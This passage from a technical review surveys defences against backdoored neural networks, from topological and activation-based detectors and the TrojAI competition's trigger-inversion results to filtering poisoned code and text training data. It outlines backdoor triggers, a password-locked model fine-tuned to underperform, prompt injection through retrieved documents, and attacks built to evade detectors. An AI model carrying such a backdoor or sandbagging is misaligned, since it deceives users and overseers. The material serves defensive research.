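The TrojAI models came from the competition's first round and classified synthetic traffic signs into five classes. Their triggers were randomly generated polygons, and each model came with about 200 clean images. Scores were lower on these models, whose variety is closer to what a buyer might face. On the DenseNet models, the topological detector was right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for ULP. Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion, rather than topology, as the two main detection strategies from the programme.

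The amount of computation also limits the method. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark used 1,496 neurons per network. In the hardest cases the algorithm had to process every neuron, pair and triple, 558 million items in all. The core computation took 28 seconds on average, on one processor core of a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. That is manageable, but the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of neurons. One layer of a language model with 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion triples, about 20 times the benchmark's number. To apply the method to a whole language model, a defender would have to select a small sample of neurons and hope that it included those in the short cut.

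### TED: an input's neighbours from layer to layer

Later work also examined what happens between shallow and deep layers, but without using loops. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TED, which uses "topology" in the looser sense of which points are neighbours and doesn't compute persistent homology. It also has a different purpose, which is to check individual inputs to a model in use. The defender can see every layer and has some clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is trojaned.

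The defender stores the activations of *m* clean images from each of the *c* classes. When a new input arrives, TED notes the predicted class. At each layer *l*, it sorts the *c* × *m* stored images by their distance from the input and records the rank *K*ₗ of the nearest one from that class. The input is then represented by the sequence

[*K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*_N].

A genuine speed-limit sign might have ranks of 4, 1, 1 and 1 in a network with four layers. If the network classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, the early layers still represent it as a stop sign, so its ranks might be 60, 45, 20 and 1. Ranks can be compared across layers even though the layers have different numbers of coordinates, which makes raw distances incomparable. A detector based on PCA learns the typical rank sequences of clean images and flags unusual ones. The defender chooses what share of clean images the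 detector may reject.

Mo and colleagues designed an attack to defeat earlier detectors. The attacker controls training and uses a generator that produces a different trigger for each image. The trigger works only on images from one class, and a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. The table compares TED with Beatrix and SCAn, each with its threshold set for about 5% false alarms on clean images. The last two columns show alarms on images from other classes that carry a trigger but should still be classified correctly by the network.

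| Dataset | TED: attacks caught | Beatrix | SCAn | TED: alarms on ineffective triggers | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| German traffic signs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.9% | 62.6% |

Mo and colleagues count the alarms on ineffective triggers as errors, though a defender might welcome some of them because an attacker altered those images. TED clearly catches more attacks on the first two datasets. But against an earlier attack with a different trigger for each image, it caught 91.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for Beatrix.

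TED also worked on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (ROC-AUC 0.997) and on photographs of 83 public figures (0.930). But it used 200 clean images per class, or 20,000 for the ImageNet subset, which is a lot for a buyer to collect.

The results on text were weaker. Mo and colleagues applied TED to BERT, an early language model, trained to recognize toxic tweets. In two attacks that alter the model's numerical representation of a single trigger word, TED caught 92% and 95% of triggered tweets but also flagged 21% and 19% of harmless ones. The other two detectors in the comparison raised even more false alarms, but a service that rejected a fifth of its harmless inputs would still be hard to use.

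TED's threshold rejects a fixed share of clean inputs, so it raises alarms at about that rate even on a clean model. An alarm is therefore not evidence that the model is trojaned. With the share set between 1% and 5%, TED caught more than 92.5% of triggered images on all three main datasets.

Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly train a network to give triggered images the ranks of clean ones. Mo and colleagues tried three indirect training objectives on MNIST, such as pulling triggered images towards the centre of the target class, and TED still caught every attack. They then mislabelled clean images from the victim class as the target, to surround the triggered images with clean images that shared their label. TED's detection rate began to fall once these made up more than 20% of the class. It fell to 50% at the most extreme setting, where the network also misclassified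 half of the target class's clean images.

Those tests did not cover Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, the attacks that led Mo and colleagues to develop TED-LaST. Another successor, *TED++* (2025), adapts the ranking to the local arrangement of the points. It had a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in almost all tests with nine attacks on three image datasets. It explicitly assumes that poisoned inputs follow a noticeably different path through the network from the target class's clean inputs. TED and its successors thus assume separate paths instead of separate groups at one layer. Where that assumption holds, all three can flag a trigger the defender has never seen.

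### Persistent homology on language-model activations

Computation is less of an obstacle if each point represents a prompt rather than a neuron, because the defender can choose how many prompts to include. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2025) applies this approach to language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each point is the model's activation at the last token of one prompt, in one layer.

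They studied two kinds of attack. The main one was prompt injection, which needs no backdoor; the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. For the other, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions to underperform deliberately unless the prompt contained a password, a backdoor trigger that restores an ability instead of causing a failure.

In the analysis of prompt injection, Fay and colleagues drew 64 groups of 4,096 activations from normal prompts and another 64 groups from attacked prompts at each layer. They computed the clusters and loops in each group, summarized them in 41 numbers and dropped the numbers that were largely redundant. Using the rest, a simple classifier distinguished normal from attacked groups with 100% accuracy in all six models.

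Attacked prompts typically produced clusters that merged at higher thresholds, along with fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression and report that it also holds for the two backdoored models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the number of loops showed no consistent trend across layers, and in two smaller models one of the measures reversed at layer 32.

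Zheng and colleagues had found the opposite for clusters, which merged at lower thresholds in trojaned networks. The two results don't conflict, because one concerns distances between prompts and the other correlations between neurons. But they do show that no single topological signature of a backdoor holds for both methods.

The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Each decision concerns a group of 4,096 prompts that are all normal or all attacked, and averaging over that many independent points reduces random variation 64-fold. The groups also overlap, because 64 groups of each kind require 262,144 draws per kind from a dataset of a little over 62,000 examples. The classifier's test groups must therefore share many activations with its training groups. A standard linear classifier judging single activations from Mistral 7B was right 99.5% of the time at the first layer and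 100% at the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the two kinds of prompt, and present the topology mainly as a way to describe how they differ.

For backdoors, this approach describes a trigger the defender already knows, because it requires thousands of prompts with the password and thousands without it, sorted into two groups. Some of the difference between the groups may also come from the password being in the text, whether or not the model has learned to respond to it.

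Fay and colleagues also tried treating each neuron as a point. For each prompt, they plotted every neuron's activation in one layer against the activation of the neuron with the same index in the next layer, then measured the loops in this two-dimensional cloud of points. Prompt injection changed the loops, and the difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depends on which neurons are paired. The layers where the loops varied most across all prompts also tended to be where normal and attacked prompts differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for the loops' total persistence. A defender could calculate that variation without labels and use it to choose which layers to inspect. However, half of the 2,000 prompts in this test were attacks. A defender looking for an unknown password would probably have no prompts that contained it, so the variation would reflect only differences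 between ordinary prompts.

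## TrojAI: which detectors succeeded in the competition

Zheng and colleagues tested their topological detector partly on models from TrojAI, IARPA's competition for trojan detectors. TrojAI tested many kinds of detector on the same models, so its results show how methods based on activations compare with the alternatives. IARPA invited proposals in May 2019, work began in 2020, and the final report appeared in January 2026. According to IARPA's web page *TrojAI*, the goal was software that could find trojans in a finished AI system before anyone deployed it. The main contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, several of which worked with universities.

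In most rounds, contestants had to determine whether a trained model contained a trojan without access to its training data, so they could not use activation clustering or spectral signatures. The dominant approaches came to be weight analysis, which examines the model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor.

### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

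The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with three partner organisations. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes NIST's two jobs as building collections of models and running detectors on models the contestants had never seen.

For each round, the testers trained clean and trojaned models and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set with its labels for teams to build their detectors with. They kept the test set secret and used it for the leaderboard. They also kept a "holdout" set secret, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions, which were allowed about every 12 hours. Teams outside the programme could enter too.

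Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on machines with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test models to the teams would have let people solve the problem by hand, whereas the programme's goal was automatic detectors. Hiding the tests also stopped teams from learning about the trojans from the models' inputs and outputs.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published image classifiers and 100 in each secret set. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models. The testers published fewer models over time to encourage detectors that did not need hundreds of examples. The language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 published models and 12 secret ones.

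The triggers also became more varied. Some image triggers were coloured polygons, and others were filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. A polygon might work only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a single model could have up to four triggers. In one of the games, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on squares of lava. The trojaned agents avoided the lava until they saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, and then headed for the lava.

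### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. The detector summarizes each layer's weights as a list of numbers, such as their mean, their extremes and their singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier, trained on models labelled clean or trojaned, then uses these numbers to predict whether the model is trojaned. Once the classifier is trained, screening is fast. One team's detector screened an entire round of malware models in about ten minutes.

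A method from the University of California, San Diego is based on one reason a backdoor might leave such a trace. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights, which the network multiplies by the activations from the previous layer. A trigger that works on every image must push very different images into the target class. The target's row therefore has to produce high scores for a much wider range of activations than the other rows, and its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. The detector adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. This works only if the activations are never negative, which is true of most common designs, and if the trigger works on images from every class.

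Comparing individual weights between models is hard because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so the five-hundredth weight in one model may not correspond to the five-hundredth in another. One team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by value before giving them to a linear classifier. On models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that recognized digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognized German traffic signs.

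Sorting made detection worse on some TrojAI models. For one design in the September 2022 image round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. The testers had typically made these models by fine-tuning (continuing to train) existing public ones, so their neurons were probably still in the original order, which made the position of each weight informative. With fine-tuned models, the detector can also subtract the original model's weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection significantly easier, which is why the programme trained models from scratch where it could.

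One team found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A likely reason is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to notice. Larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more labelled examples to avoid learning accidental patterns.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion treats the unknown trigger as something to solve for. In the simplest version for images, the defender looks for a mask *m*, which determines where the trigger goes, and a pattern *p*, which determines what it looks like. Applying them to a clean image *x* gives

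*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*,

where *m* is 0 for pixels that stay as they are and 1 for pixels that the pattern replaces. For a suspected target class *t*, the defender adjusts *m* and *p* to make

*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

as small as possible, averaged over some clean images. The first term is large when the network *f* fails to classify the altered image as *t*. The second is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. Nearly any class has some large patch that will produce it. A very small patch that works on many images is more suspicious, because a planted trigger gives the network a shortcut to the target class.

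The defender doesn't know the target class and may have to repeat the search for every class. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and its partners, saves time by working on one class at a time and favouring those whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors took even longer to scan, since each picture contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. Existing methods took 50 hours per model on average in a round that allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes.

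A search that works by small adjustments can't be applied directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words. It had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models and came first in two rounds.

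For language models, the same group searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Their method, BAIT, adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts as the possible first word of that output, then follows the most likely continuations. If a model has learned to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information", the rest of that sentence should be abnormally likely after "Click", even without the trigger.

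All these searches assume something about the backdoor. Most assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and they have trouble with triggers that resemble ordinary features of the data. An attacker can also make the search harder, as some of the programme's own contractors showed with GRASP, an attack on inversion. In an ordinary trojaned model, slightly changing an input that carries the trigger barely changes the output, which helps a gradual search find the trigger. GRASP removes this stability, and detectors that relied on it missed the backdoor.

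### Scores by round

The table gives each approach's best ROC-AUC from the final report's main tables, for selected rounds. A dash means those tables have no score.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
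| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game agents, fixed lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game agents, random lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
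| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

These scores are probably a little flattering, because they are the best of several attempts and the teams wrote the technical chapters about their own methods. The last column is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes methods that don't search for a trigger. SRI's method for game agents, for example, measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in what it sees. Seeing lava no longer makes a trojaned agent less likely to move towards it.

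Both approaches work on many kinds of model. The two object-detection rounds are the most useful comparison, because the task stayed the same while the models became more varied. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, whereas the February 2023 round used several of each. The linear weight-analysis method's score fell from 0.96 to at most 0.56, little better than guessing, while trigger inversion's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

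NIST's *Results*, part of the leaderboard's documentation, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality.

### Where activations came in

The topological detector, which looks for loops in the correlations between neurons, was one of SRI's methods. Reese and colleagues describe it as highly competitive, but they list results by team rather than by method, so it's unclear how much the detector contributed to SRI's scores. On first-round models, Purdue's trigger inversion scored 0.91, while Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.87 and 0.69 for the topological detector. The comparison is rough because the test sets were different, but it doesn't suggest that topology had an advantage.

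SRI also developed TopoTrigger. Like the topological detector, it uses persistent homology, but it analyses the pixels of a candidate trigger rather than activations. Ordinary trigger inversion often produces specks scattered over the image, whereas a real polygon is a single connected shape, so TopoTrigger's search penalises candidates made of separate pieces. It also looks for several different candidates, in case the first is wrong, and passes their shape, colour and effect on the model to a classifier. Detection got worse without either the penalty or the search for different candidates. TopoTrigger is good evidence that topology can help describe a trigger, but it doesn't test whether backdoors leave a topological mark inside the network.

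Contestants had clean inputs at best, which may not activate a backdoor. Trigger inversion can produce inputs closer to the real trigger, and these seemed to help another of SRI's methods, which summarizes the gradients of the weights, meaning how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. In the image round of September 2022, gradients from candidate triggered inputs gave a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for similar summaries of the weights alone. The figures for PDF malware were 0.91 and 0.67. In the harder object-detection round, however, the gradient method scored 0.51, possibly because the candidates did not activate the real backdoors.

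Activation geometry was more useful as part of a trigger search. The Purdue group's FeatureRE relies on the observation that the activations of triggered inputs tend to lie on a flat surface, at right angles to the directions that represent ordinary features. It searches for a change to the input that moves activations onto such a surface. The change doesn't have to be a patch, so FeatureRE can also find triggers that alter the style of a whole image. It detected trojaned models with 93% accuracy in the group's own tests, which used standard research datasets rather than TrojAI's hidden models.

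PSMA (permutation symmetric meta analysis), another SRI method, has a different task and uses only activations. It is a neural network that receives the activations of one incoming input and of up to 300 reference images. One version decides whether to reject the input, and the other changes the activations so that the model gives the right answer. SRI trained PSMA on 288 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, with examples of clean and triggered images for each. PSMA learned from these examples which differences in activations matter, so it needs no explicit assumption such as latent separability. But training it requires trojaned models with known triggers, and later triggers must be similar enough to those.

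The programme scored PSMA in a round on mitigation, where the aim was to disable backdoors rather than detect them. The measure was fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀,

where *A* is the attack success rate, *C* is the accuracy on clean inputs, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the treatment. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1. The table compares both versions of PSMA with a simple method that deletes some of the network's weights.

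| Method | Attack success rate after | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the final report gives 0.94 for the corrected version instead of 0.97. The other columns favour 0.94. If half the models were trojaned, and both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy started close to 100%, the average fidelity would be

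(0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.94,

and the same calculation reproduces the other two scores in the table. Either figure is a strong result for a defence based on activations. Neither is a ROC-AUC, so PSMA's score can't be compared with those of the detectors, and it doesn't tell a buyer whether a model is trojaned.

PSMA was less effective with unsuitable reference images. In a separate test of the correcting version, the attack success rate was 17.8% with reference images of the right kind and 29.0% with images from elsewhere. Clean accuracy fell from about 97% to about 90%.

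### The perfect scores on language models

Four teams scored a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. Yet the final report's executive summary calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete. Several features of the round help explain the difference.

The hidden test set had only 12 models. If six were trojaned and a detector's scores followed a bell curve in each group, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 would still rank all 12 perfectly about 40% of the time. The round also had no holdout set, so the testers lacked their usual check on tuning through repeated submissions. BAIT's result is more convincing than a single perfect score because BAIT also scored perfectly on its first attempt at a revised version of the round. In the Purdue group's own tests on 125 language models, only 12 of them from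 TrojAI, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

The testers had made all the language models by fine-tuning existing ones, since training from scratch would have cost too much. A defender who has the original model can therefore look at what changed. The backdoors were also easy to expose because each one paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and fine-tuning had trained the model on both repeatedly. For example, when a prompt ended in "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words, because these words appeared together far more often in the fine-tuning data than in ordinary text.

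The two perfect detectors that Reese and colleagues describe in detail both exploit this kind of memorization. BAIT looks for a response that the model completes too readily. SRI's method generates text and measures how much more likely the rest of a passage is given its start than on its own. Both signals would be less clear if the attacker's output varied. For a later round, in October 2024, the testers trained models that answered the question properly and then advertised a made-up product. These models composed new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no single response to recover.

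The April 2024 models also had very reliable backdoors, because the testers accepted only models with an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. An attacker may be content with much less, since a trigger that works one time in five will still work often if thousands of people use the model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute therefore ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round, all with success rates below 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors, but the fall from 1.00 to about chance is large enough to take seriously.

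The same researchers ran a similar test on the question-answering round of August 2023 and found a much smaller effect. Models in that round had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how often the backdoor produced its intended answer. Most of the substitutes scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Across all detectors submitted up to March 2024, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Some of those detectors had scored so poorly to begin with that their scores could not fall much, but the size of the fall was not strongly related to the original score.

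Less reliable backdoors are not always harder to detect. The difference may have arisen because the language-model detectors depended on near-perfect memorization, which weakens when a backdoor often fails. The question-answering detectors may have relied on changes that remain even when the backdoor works only occasionally. The researchers did not test either idea.

### Overfitting and poor transfer

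A detector trained on labelled models can overfit, learning the peculiarities of those models instead of what trojans have in common. The testers looked for this in the fourth round, in February 2021. Several early submissions from the team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the published models but better on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set, as one would expect if the team had reduced the overfitting. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so the teams did not appear to be learning the hidden answers from the leaderboard.

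The testers also ran detectors from each of the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. The best third-round detectors from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did poorly on the other rounds, and SRI's fourth-round detectors did not transfer well to the earlier ones. Transfer should have been easy, since all three rounds involved classifying images. Some of the Purdue and Rutgers team's fourth-round entries did better, working well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones.

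Moving from images to text, or from text to malware, took far more work. The general idea usually carried over, but each team had to rebuild much of its detector. Even within a round, detectors were very sensitive to details that a buyer often wouldn't know, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Many detectors worked well despite changes in network design and source data, but the linear method's collapse on the second object-detection round means this can't be true of every detector.

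Combining detectors from different teams improved predictions. In the third round, the testers trained a classifier to combine the outputs of five detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.149 on the holdout models, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from any one team. In the sixth round, on text, the losses were 0.218 and 0.280. The teams' detectors evidently made different mistakes. A buyer could also combine detectors, but would need labelled models similar to the suspect one to train the classifier.

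### Clean models that looked trojaned

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some came from models that made many mistakes, because a detector can mistake a consistent error for the effect of a trigger. Others came from natural trojans. Trigger inversion is particularly prone to flagging these because it searches for any small pattern that changes the model's answer and cannot directly distinguish patterns planted by an attacker from those that arose naturally.

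The Purdue group's Ex-Ray uses activations to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. When a search finds a patch that makes the network classify *V* images as *T*, Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between a *V* image and a *T* image, also swap the network's answers. It then does the same for *V* images with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch resembles real features of *T* and is probably natural. If they don't, the patch relies on something foreign to *T*. Adding this check improved the accuracy of several existing detectors by 2% to 41%.

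To find out which clean models caused false alarms, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in a round and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The fifth round had the most, with 36 out of 252.

The clean models that detectors wrongly flagged had often been trained differently from other clean models. In the fourth and fifth rounds, they tended to receive stronger adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to mislead it. Half of the 36 flagged in the fifth round had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But many clean models with the same settings went unflagged, and the pattern changed from round to round. For the second round, the Purdue group had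 reported the reverse, attributing natural triggers to a lack of adversarial training. The researchers could not say whether the flagged models contained trigger-like weaknesses or were just unfamiliar to the detectors.

They looked for such weaknesses in the image models of September 2022. For each model, they designed patches to cause a consistent error and placed them on the traffic sign or in the background. On trojaned models, a patch sometimes turned into a copy of the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. Large ones were very effective, but they covered much of the sign or competed with it for influence on the network's output. No patch of about the same size and position as a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always did.

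The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores. That is reasonable for the round they tested, but only one of the 108 clean models in that round had fooled at least half of the teams' detectors, and they did not run the test on the fifth round, where false alarms were much more common. The difference in success rate is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because trigger inversion seldom recovers a planted trigger exactly. On object detectors, ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while patches found in clean models could work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also compares the model's confidence in each altered box before raising an alarm.

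## Filtering poisoned text and code from training data

TrojAI's contestants usually had only a finished model, but a company that fine-tunes a language model on data from the web or from contractors can inspect every training example first, so it can use activation clustering and spectral signatures. The 2018 test of activation clustering on film reviews found all the poisoned reviews, but that network only classified each review as positive or negative. Many current models generate text instead of assigning labels, which makes both methods harder to apply.

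### What changes when the model writes text

Both methods examine one class at a time, but a model that answers questions has no classes, since almost every training example has its own answer. The defender has to analyze all the examples together, and the difference in activations between football and chemistry questions may be much larger than the effect of a trigger.

The output is also many tokens long, and the attacker may change only some of them. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that kept the correct answer and added a sentence telling the reader to click on a malicious link. Averaging the activations over all the tokens dilutes the effect of that sentence, but a defender who uses a single position may pick the wrong one.

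Clean text can also form several clusters. When Wu and colleagues plotted the last-layer activations of a model trained on poisoned trivia questions, the clean examples formed two separate groups, and so did the poisoned ones. An algorithm that divides such data into two clusters could easily fail to separate the clean examples from the poisoned ones.

### Clustering and spectral tests on code

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) tested both methods on models that process code, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. The triggers were odd variable names or lines of code that do nothing. The table gives averages over five attacks.

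| Task | Activation clustering: poison caught | Clean flagged | Spectral signatures: poison caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 27.2% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 13.1% |
| Finding duplicate code | 22.8% | 34.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Searching for code | 16.8% | 26.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Repairing code | 55.0% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

Most of these results are no better than flagging examples at random, which would catch the same share of poisoned and clean examples. Activation clustering did better on code repair, but only because it caught over 98% of the poisoned examples in two of the five attacks; it caught at most 33% in the other three. The first two tasks do have class labels, so missing labels can't be the only problem.

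The paper's own detector, KillBadCode, uses a simple statistical model instead of activations. It trains the model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code, then deletes each token in the suspect code in turn and measures how much more predictable the code becomes. Adding up these effects over the whole dataset exposes tokens that are out of place wherever they occur. KillBadCode caught all the poisoned code on all four tasks and flagged between 2% and 10% of the clean code. Against two adaptive attacks that used more natural triggers, it still caught about 95% of the poisoned code on average.

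That approach depends on an unusual trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* examines an attack without one, in which the attacker replaces safe code with working but vulnerable code and leaves the description unchanged. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both did badly against it. Activation clustering had a best F1 score of 0.40, even when 20% of the data was poisoned, and one version of it flagged 61% of the examples in unpoisoned data. An ordinary security scanner that reads the code directly scored 0.70 when 20% of the data was poisoned, but only 0.40 when 5% was.

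### Tuning spectral signatures for code models

Poor results could also come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined this for models that summarize Python functions in English. The attacker wanted the model to describe any function containing the trigger as "load from the disk safely". The study used three kinds of trigger:

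- a fixed piece of dead code (code that has no effect);
- dead code that a set of grammar rules generates afresh for each function;
- variable names chosen to suit each function, which the study calls an "adaptive" trigger. The name means that the trigger adapts to the code, not that the attacker is responding to a particular defence.

With 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, all nine attacks succeeded every time when there was no defence.

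Le and colleagues varied three settings of the filter: the number of top singular vectors, *k*, used to score each example; the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5); and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). The original method uses *k* = 1, but later work on code usually uses *k* = 10. There were 28 combinations for each attack, or 252 experiments in total. The table compares the attack success rate after filtering with the usual setting (*k* = 10) and with the best one found.

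| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Grammar-generated | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grammar-generated | 5% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Grammar-generated | 10% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Suited to each function | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suited to each function | 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suited to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

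Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting fell short of the best one in six of the nine cases, by 41.7 percentage points on average. The attack success rate differs in only five of those cases. In the sixth, both settings stopped the attack and only the quality of the summaries differed. The best settings were also identified in hindsight, because finding them required retraining the model after each filter and testing it with the real trigger.

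The clearest pattern is that a larger *k* works better when only 1% of the data is poisoned. The attack success rate after filtering averaged 10.8% for *k* of 10 or more, compared with 97.8% for *k* of 3 or less. This is probably because so little poison adds little variance, so the direction it creates ranks below many natural ones and a small *k* leaves it out. Le and colleagues recommend a small *k* at the two higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the attack success rate averaged 75.9% for a small *k* and 82.2% for a large one, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

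The choice of model also mattered. CodeBERT's representations worked better against both kinds of dead code, while CodeT5's worked better against the variable names. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that the filter missed were longer on average than the ones it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter. The scores evidently depend partly on ordinary properties of the code, such as its length.

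A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so Le and colleagues suggest estimating it from the model's test score. If an attacker poisoned a dataset before its owner split off a test set, the test set also contains poisoned examples, and a trojaned model gets those right, which raises its score. A clean model scored 17.7 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100. Trojaned models scored about 26 on test sets with 10% poison. A score well above published results therefore suggests heavy poisoning, and the defender uses a small *k*. Otherwise, the defender assumes light poisoning and uses a large *k*. This method takes little compute, but it fails if the attacker poisoned only the training examples. Even when the test set is poisoned, the method can't distinguish light poisoning from none, because scores at the 1% rate were between 17.4 and 19.5.

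They also looked for a measure that predicts whether a filter will stop the attack, to avoid retraining the model for every setting. Recall, the share of poison caught, predicted it poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, at 0.76. If a share *p* of the data is poisoned and the filter removes a share *r* with recall *R*, this measure equals

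1 − *p*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *r*).

For a given *p* and *r*, the new measure rises whenever recall does. Since *r* took only two similar values, the two measures should rank the settings in nearly the same order at any one poisoning rate. Yet the reported correlations at a 5% poisoning rate are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the new measure, which is hard to explain. A defender can't calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned, so the new one is mainly useful to researchers.

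Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Raising *k* from 10 to 50 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the variable names and from 100% to 50% for the grammar-generated code. It made no difference to the fixed trigger, which still worked every time. The figures are round, so they may come from only a few test examples. The filter's settings also relied on knowing the poisoning rate.

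### Clustering gradients instead of activations

For question-answering models, Wu and colleagues used gradients of the weights, as one of SRI's TrojAI detectors had, but computed them separately for each training example. They chose the gradient of the output layer, which turns the last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one training example, that gradient is

*G* = Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *e*ₜ) *h*ₜᵀ,

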